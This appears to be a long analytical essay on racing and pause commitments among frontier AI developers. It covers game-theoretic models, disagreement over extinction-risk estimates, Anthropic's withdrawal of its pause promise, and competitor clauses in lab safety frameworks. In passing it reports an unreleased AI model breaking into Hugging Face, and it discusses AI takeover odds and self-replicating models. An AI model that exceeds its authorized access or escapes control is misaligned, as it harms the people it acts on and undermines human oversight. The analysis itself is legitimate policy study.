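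The evolutionary part of this model fits frontier AI poorly. It assumes that many developers learn from many races, but only a few companies are near the front, and one catastrophe could end the competition for all of them. The argument for a penalty does not need this assumption, because a single company that calculates its own interest would respond to it in the same way.

All three models imply that a voluntary pledge cannot restrain developers who gain by breaking it unless a breach has consequences. In Gan's model of laboratories, the remedy is a rule on research that binds every lab. His model of two countries requires inspectors and a credible threat to restart development, while Han and colleagues rely on a penalty that developers accept when they sign. The accord's auditors could supply some of the necessary information, but they have no pledge on the speed of development to check,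 and nobody has to act if a company breaks the promises it did make.

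## Developers who disagree about the risk

In most of the models so far, every player has the same estimate of the risk. Real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the risk is small may end a pause that all its rivals want to continue.

### What people at rival companies say

On September 8, 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* noted that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. According to Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk's figure is around 20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any figure a guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust."

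Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" on July 30 but refused to give even a range, as TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported. Six weeks later he called even a 10% risk of extinction "unacceptable" and said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). In October he said the world "should accept some harm from AI" for the sake of its benefits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Accepting some harm is compatible with rejecting a 10% risk of extinction, since most harms are far less severe than extinction.

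Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is much more worried. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In a November lecture he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they would be dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage (Wilkins 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). If developers built AI as fast as they could, he expected "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover".

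These figures measure different things. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The periods differ too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the Anthropic researcher's estimate for "within the next decade" and then restates it as a risk by 2030. If the danger is spread evenly over time, a 10% risk over ten years is only about a 4% risk over four years.

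In the two-by-two games, p is the chance of a catastrophe if somebody races. Most published figures may understate p because they are overall forecasts, which already allow for the possibility that governments or companies will slow down. Christiano's 50/50 estimate is the closest of these figures to p.

Shendruk mainly objects that no data support any of these numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, agrees that anybody who gives a number is making "a wild guess". But developers still have to decide whether to pause, and their guesses will affect that decision.

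### One race, two games

In the earlier example, with catastrophe valued at −100, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when p passes 20%. Suppose two rival developers agree about everything except p, which the optimist puts at 10% and the pessimist at 30%.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's payoffs | 80 | 60 | 39.5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
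| Pessimist's payoffs | 40 | 60 | 8.5 | −23 | Assurance game |

Both developers promise to pause if the other does, but only the pessimist would keep this promise. If each assumes that the other shares its estimate of the risk, the optimist will take the pessimist's sincere offer for a bluff, and the pessimist will expect the optimist to keep its word. The pessimist should pause if it thinks the optimist is more than 61% likely to pause, so its mistake could lead it to pause alone and receive a payoff of −23.

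If the developers know each other's estimates, both will race. The pessimist would like a joint pause, but it knows the optimist will race whatever the pessimist does. Repeated play could still make a joint pause possible, because even the optimist prefers pausing together (a payoff of 60) to racing together (39.5). The threat of renewed racing would keep the optimist to its promise if its discount factor were at least 0.49.

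A published estimate can therefore help a rival judge whether a promise is credible, but only if the estimate is fairly precise. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% includes values on both sides of the switching point in this example. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Musk's range as 10% to 20%, the top of which just reaches the switching point.

### The unilateralist's curse

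With more than two developers, disagreement creates a problem even if none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can alone take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each relies on a private and imperfect estimate of the action's value, so whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, did so in 1859.

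The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since they valued the item more highly than all the other bidders did.

Suppose that five developers are deciding whether to go ahead with a more capable model, and that going ahead is truly worth −1 to the world. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high. A developer proceeds if its estimate is positive, which requires an error of more than 1. The chance of that is 1 − Φ(1), or 16%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that at least one of the five proceeds is

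1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%.

A majority of the five would make the same mistake only 3% of the time.

| True value of proceeding | One developer is wrong | At least one of five is wrong | A majority of five is wrong | The average of five estimates is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 17% | 13% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

The problem grows with the number of developers. When proceeding is worth −1, the chance that at least one proceeds is 29% with two developers and 82% with ten.

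Now suppose that the five have paused, and each has promised to stay paused only as long as all the others do. If one wrongly decides that it is safe to continue, its decision releases the other four from their promises, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. This is worse than the original curse, in which the other four would have held back, because developers that still think the danger is serious now race too.

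Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of the curse, in which an action needs everyone to take part, so any one person can block it. Stop The AI Race's proposed promise has this structure, because each lab pauses only if every other lab does. If a joint pause is truly worth +1 and five developers judge it as in the example, the pause fails to start 58% of the time.

A pause also has to last through more than one decision. If the five developers made fresh and independent estimates every three months, the pause would have only a 3% chance of lasting four rounds. This figure is too pessimistic because real estimates change less from one quarter to the next, but new evidence still gives each developer more chances to make a mistake.

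### Pooling evidence, voting and shared tests

The most obvious remedy is for developers to share what they know. If the five in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the average, they would wrongly proceed only 1.3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and that some evidence is dangerous to share. They cite Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions, but AI developers started from very different beliefs.

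Developers that still disagree can let a majority decide. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic developer would help. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide for the group, which would reduce the chance of error from 58% to 16% because only one estimate would count. Developers could also agree in advance that none of them would proceed after a certain test result, so that a single measurement would replace five separate judgments. A test as unreliable as one developer's judgment would be wrong 16% of the time, and a test with errors half as large would be wrong 2% of the time.

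Scientists have paused research by agreement before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop working on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming.

A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to proceed matters only if all the others have decided against, so it should judge the value of proceeding as if they had. In that case, four other developers with similar evidence would have reached the opposite conclusion, which is a reason to doubt its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a developer acts on it, assuming that the true values of such projects are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With four developers, the estimate should be above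 1. On the same assumptions, the cutoff for five is about 1.13, which reduces the chance of wrongly proceeding in the example from 58% to 8%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related point that the curse affects only those who act alone without allowing for it.

These remedies deal with honest disagreement. A different problem arises when a developer gains by racing while its rivals pause, because it may race even if it accepts the majority's view of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a vote among five nations in which one intends to go ahead regardless of the result. They suggest that the other four might exclude it, since it would influence their decisions without giving up any of its own freedom.

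A vote among frontier developers would leave out most people who thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build, because few of them started companies to build it. Even the majority of developers would therefore probably be more optimistic than a wider group of experts.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculations above treat the developers' errors as independent, but developers read the same research, use similar methods and hire each other's staff, and all have a financial reason to believe their models are safe. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one developer wrongly proceeds falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority is wrong rises from 3% to about 11%. Correlation therefore weakens the curse and makes voting less useful. If the errors were identical, both figures would be 16%.

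A shared bias is worse. If every developer overestimates the value of proceeding by 1 in addition to its random error, each is wrong half the time and so is the majority, which makes voting no better than tossing a coin. Outside evaluators might help more than a vote if they don't share the bias.

Caution can also be a mistake. If proceeding were actually worth +1, and the five developers had agreed to stay paused until all of them wanted to resume, they would wrongly stay paused 58% of the time because the most pessimistic developer would decide for everyone. A majority vote is safer here, since it is wrong only 3% of the time, whether the mistake is pausing or proceeding.

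Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their advice, since many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because most people were too deferential. Excessive deference is hardly a problem in frontier AI, where companies earn more by moving first. Unlike extinction, a mistaken pause is also reversible, although it delays whatever benefits the technology brings.

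### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

Sharing evidence about the danger can also reveal how advanced each developer is, which may make the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using the first formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

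If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The leader doesn't choose a higher safety level because the second team could then overtake it by cutting its own safety.

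If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams take risks. A disaster is then likely only if all the teams are weak. If nobody knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses the same level of safety. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
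|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams are ignorant. If they aren't, knowing about their rivals can raise or lower it. With two teams, public knowledge raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second, where enmity is weaker and taking risks does more to help a weak team win.

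The model assumes that the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this. In their version, two states compete, and a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

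When states learn their rivals' capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. In one example, public knowledge of capabilities increases the danger when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, and reduces it below that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and a hurried race into space followed. In the missile race, the harm came from secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and American planners could not check his claim, so they believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

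Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results openly. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how much longer a bomb would take, and it spent far more to build one faster. If AI developers become similarly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence, news that a rival is close behind will become more dangerous.

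Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then chooses less safety, because its own precautions protect it less. Safety can fall by half if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and losing is as bad as a disaster.

These results seem to conflict with "Cooperating against Catastrophe", in which faster news about rivals never makes pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn by racing again, which deters cheating. In both of the older models, each side chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information to decide how hard to compete but not to enforce a promise. Developers that want to support a pause therefore have reason to let an evaluator confirm that they have stopped,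 and to share evidence of danger, without publishing how capable their best internal models are. A shared safety test is harder to handle, because every developer could also learn from detailed scores how close its rivals were. An evaluator could reduce that problem by announcing only whether each model had passed.

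## Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on September 19, 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for those models. The promise applied whether or not Anthropic's rivals also paused.

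Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company described the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed, and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

### What the promise required

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make it very hard for criminals and terrorists to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Before Anthropic deployed it, expert testers had to try and fail to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic would stop training if the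 security measures weren't ready, and would delay the release if only the deployment measures were missing.

Anthropic also said it would test each model at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the dangerous level.

The promise depended on Anthropic's own safeguards and not on its rivals' behaviour, so it was not a conditional pause commitment. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research group GovAI, that the second version broadened this exception. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach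 the same level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In the new policy, Anthropic attributed the withdrawal to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

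This amounts to claiming that P is greater than S. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep to a pause that its rivals had joined.

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second reason was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

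Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, however, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the requirements that soon without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could make its published risk assessments misleading. Karnofsky also wrote that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the official explanation.

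### Schelling's ways to make a promise credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim promises not to go to the police, but both men know that he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to an act he could be blackmailed for, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The promise then becomes credible because the kidnapper could expose the victim for breaking it.

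A company that promises to pause in a few years has the same difficulty as the victim. It may be sincere, but its rivals and critics have to guess what it will want when the time comes. Schelling described several ways to deal with this.

One way to make a promise credible is to give up the option of breaking it, as a general does by burning the bridge behind his own army. Anthropic gave up very little. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have made the promise cheaper to keep but no harder to break. Its later computing agreements, however, many of which run for years, make a pause more expensive.

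A promise can also stake the speaker's reputation, and the 2023 policy relied heavily on this. Anthropic published its promise, named the conditions, and committed to sharing test results where possible. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the UK government, repeated that the policy required a pause if safety work fell behind. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, added to the stake by telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

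Schelling's third device is to hand the decision to someone with different incentives. In a later lecture on self-command, he described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would mail if they failed a drug test. Schelling also pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because people will lend to or trade with a company only if they can hold it to its word. The 2023 policy gave no outsider the power to hold Anthropic to its promise. Anthropic announced that its board would have to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, but this did not give the trust a veto. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, the trust gained the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, which is useful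 but does not let it order a pause.

The last device is to divide a large promise into small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating on any one step and each can see whether the other is still cooperating. Anthropic did work in steps. It defined level 3 in detail and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. It introduced the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, although earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. But no rival had to do anything in return, so Anthropic's progress from one level to the next did not build the mutual trust that Schelling had in mind.

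The promise's main weakness was that Anthropic's board could change the policy whenever it thought a pause would be a mistake, which is exactly when the promise would have mattered. Critics and staff often compared the policy to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast while he listened to the Sirens, but those ropes worked because he had told his crew to ignore any later order to untie him.

### How much a reputation can enforce

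Since reputation was doing most of the work, the promise could be expected to hold only if Anthropic's reputation for keeping its word was worth more than the gain from breaking it. Suppose that this reputation is worth V in each period, starting with the next one, and that a company loses it permanently by breaking a promise. With a discount factor of δ, the loss is δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). The company therefore keeps its promise if

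one-time gain from breaking it ≤ δV / (1 − δ).

This is the condition for a grim trigger, except that customers, recruits and regulators punish by withdrawing their trust, instead of a rival punishing by racing. If V is 10 a year and δ is 0.95, the reputation is worth 190, so keeping the promise is better when breaking it would gain less than that.

A decisive race makes the condition for keeping the promise harder to meet. The gain from breaking the promise is larger because it may include winning the race, and a reputation for keeping promises may be useful for only a short time. If there is a chance q each year that somebody wins, and the reputation is worth nothing after that, δ(1 − q) replaces the discount factor δ.

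| Chance each year that someone wins the race | Largest gain that the reputation outweighs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 190 |
| 10% | 59 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 50% | 9 |

A company that expects decades of ordinary competition is in the first row, while one that expects AI to surpass people at everything within a year or two, as Amodei did at Davos, is nearer the last. So reputation may do the least to restrain the developers that take the prospect of superintelligence most seriously.

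Keeping the promise can also reduce V. Anthropic argued that a company that fell behind would lose its influence, and a reputation for caution is probably worth less to a company whose models few people use. Finally, the formula assumes that everyone can tell when a company has broken its promise. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, every figure in the table halves. Ambiguous thresholds make breaches harder to notice because the company itself judges whether its model has crossed one.

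### Audience costs

The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in a 1994 article on international crises. In his model, two states confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a loss of support at home that grows as the crisis goes on. A public threat is therefore more credible than a private one. Fearon found that the state whose leader faces the higher audience costs is less likely to back down, and he suggested that this gives democracies an advantage.

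The same idea applies to a public promise to pause. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with T = 70, R = 60, P = 38.5 and S = 7, suppose a developer loses A, the audience cost, if it races after promising to pause. If its rival pauses, the developer does better by keeping its promise when A is more than 10 (70 − 60). If its rival races, A must be more than 31.5 (38.5 − 7).

An unconditional promise like Anthropic's therefore requires an audience cost about three times as high as a conditional one does. At an audience cost of 20, the developer would pause if its rival paused, but would abandon an unconditional promise if its rival raced. This fits Kaplan's explanation to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

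Fearon's argument also requires an audience that objects when the leader backs down. Anthropic's audiences want different things. People who joined or supported the company because of its promises may object when it withdraws them, while investors may object more to a pause than to a withdrawn promise.

### How people reacted

Much of the press described the change as a retreat. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* records that Sarah Myers West, who helps run the institute, had understood the pledge to mean that Anthropic "would stop building" tools it could not control.

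The sharpest criticism came from people who work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on. Ruben Bloom, who works on the forum LessWrong, recalled that staff had once reassured him that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He said that after the company did so, they pointed to the scaling policy instead, and that this too was now gone. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

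Yudkowsky's remark suggests that breaking a promise damages a company's reputation only among people who expected it to keep the promise. Williams and Freund were less worried about the change than others were, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what had been lost. Drake Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version, although he thought the new one was better. He also wrote that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement by making the promises sound more ironclad than they were. Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026.

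Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks after 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund feared that some of these companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, liked the new emphasis on published risk reports, but he was concerned that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow slowly, with no single moment that caused alarm.

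Any loss of customers is harder to see. KPMG later agreed to make Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees, according to Anthropic, and by September the company was heading for a very large share offering. This does not show that the withdrawal was harmless, still less that it helped. Businesses may have bought Claude because it was good at their work, and sales might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept its promise. By April, Anthropic had also had a public confrontation with the US Department of War, for which even Mowshowitz gave it credit, so its reputation was changing for other reasons too. Still, given these commercial results, customers probably did not penalize Anthropic enough to deter another company from withdrawing a similar promise.

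### An open revision or a broken promise

In Anthropic's defence, it had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it followed the procedure it had set out for doing so. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal on which Anthropic drew, called for developers to hold back when their safeguards were inadequate, but it already contained an exception for reckless competitors. Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the proposal, quotes a passage that would let a developer continue if others were racing ahead and the developer had exhausted every other way of stopping them. He also says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to improve their safeguards and to give regulators something to build on.

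Defenders also argue that the old promise had begun to do harm. Williams and Freund describe three choices that Anthropic would have had if its safeguards had fallen behind. It could have paused and lost ground to its rivals. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, explained why, and taken on duties that it expected to meet. They prefer the third. The new policy requires Anthropic to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them, and keep the level 3 safeguards. Anthropic also made some weaker promises that depend on what its competitors do.

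These duties are clearer than the old requirements for level 4, which Anthropic never fully defined, but they are also much easier to meet. The safety goals are not binding, outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances, and none of the new duties requires Anthropic to pause if it finds the risk unacceptable. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a freedom every AI company already had.

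The charge that Anthropic broke a promise rests on what it led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that commitments are meant to hold when circumstances are unfavourable. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying such policies were meant to show that rules of this kind could work and so make them easier to turn into law.

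The right to revise is a weaker defence than it first appears. Readers of the 2023 policy could expect Anthropic to change its tests and add new levels, since the company had said most updates would be incremental. The only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, and by Anthropic's own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen in February 2026. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But nobody has shown that the company trained or released a model in breach of the pause promise while it was in force.

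The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic should have paused. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given the company's aims, but should still be held to account. Williams and Freund regret that a pause can no longer serve as a credible warning, since a company that stopped despite great harm to its own interests would be hard to ignore. Karnofsky replies that as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, a pause by one company would probably look like a false alarm.

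The penalty for openly revising a promise also affects a company's incentives. Suppose a company's reputation is worth 190, breaking a promise gains it 50, and outsiders would notice a quiet breach half the time. The company then loses 95 on average from a quiet breach. If the penalty for an open revision is less than 50, the company will give up its promise whenever that is convenient. If the penalty is more than 95, a company that has already decided to break its promise will do better to hide it. Critics who want companies to keep their promises, and to admit it when they will not, therefore need a penalty between 50 and 95.

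## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with three weaker promises in "Commitments Related to Competitors", an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). These are competitor clauses, which make a company's duties depend on what other developers do. Their wording is unchanged in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

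OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, has its own clause. Google DeepMind and Meta included looser versions in their February 2025 safety frameworks. All six clauses have the form "if rivals do X, we do Y".

| Clause | If rivals do this | The company does this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lead clause | None will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can make a strong argument that its own model is safe |
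| Anthropic, matching clause | All that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Must delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic, upleveling clause | One adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI | One develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its own safeguards, but must stay stricter than that rival |
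| Google DeepMind | Others do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt its own |
| Meta | One has already made a catastrophic misuse possible | May conclude that its own model adds no unique danger, and so need not stop |

### What Anthropic would have to do

Anthropic's two clauses about delay apply only to models it calls highly capable, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. In February, its working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the test was whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether automated research had probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven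 difficult to operationalize".

None of the clauses mentions a pause by competitors. If all Anthropic's competitors stopped before any of them had a highly capable model, the lead clause would apply, and Anthropic would have to hold back until it could show that its model was safe. If a competitor already had such a model and stopped because it could not show that the model was safe, Anthropic would probably be free to continue. It would not be in the lead, and the matching clause covers only competitors that can make a strong argument for safety. The competitor might argue that it had contained the danger by locking the model away, but Anthropic would decide whether to accept that argument.

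The duty to delay under the lead clause is also easier to end than to trigger. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but the duty ends as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

### What OpenAI may do

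OpenAI set a higher standard of proof for loosening its safeguards. It must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI must also judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and share information to show that its safeguards are still stricter than the rival's.

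OpenAI announced the policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the clause with the words "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) made the broader complaint in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI using the clause, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much this baseline risk affected the decision.

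OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) gave two reasons in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and its Astra model seemed close to Critical capability in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating, its first, still under the existing framework. OpenAI was still working on new rules for training when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* four weeks later. The framework requires safeguards for Critical systems during development as well as before release, so if the new rules keep the competitor clause, a rival's carelessness could lead OpenAI to loosen the conditions under which it trains its models.

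### Starting strict or starting lax

From 2024 until February 2026, an exception much like OpenAI's clause allowed Anthropic to lower its strict safeguards if its competitors were lax. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reversed the starting point, so Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

If a company always knew exactly what its rivals were doing, "pause unless they race" and "race unless they pause" would lead to the same action every time. When it cannot tell, it follows its policy's default, which is the action before "unless". Two companies that default to pausing will therefore pause through a period of uncertainty, while two that default to racing will race through it, even if each would have been glad to stop.

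### Two companies can keep their promises and still race

Suppose that companies A and B each promise, "I will pause if and only if you pause." A keeps its promise if both companies pause or if both race. B keeps its promise in exactly the same cases, so the second promise adds nothing to the first. If both companies are racing when they make the promises, they can keep racing indefinitely without breaking them.

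Adding companies does not settle whether they pause or race. If each of five companies promises to pause if and only if the other four do, they all keep their promises only when all five pause or all five race.

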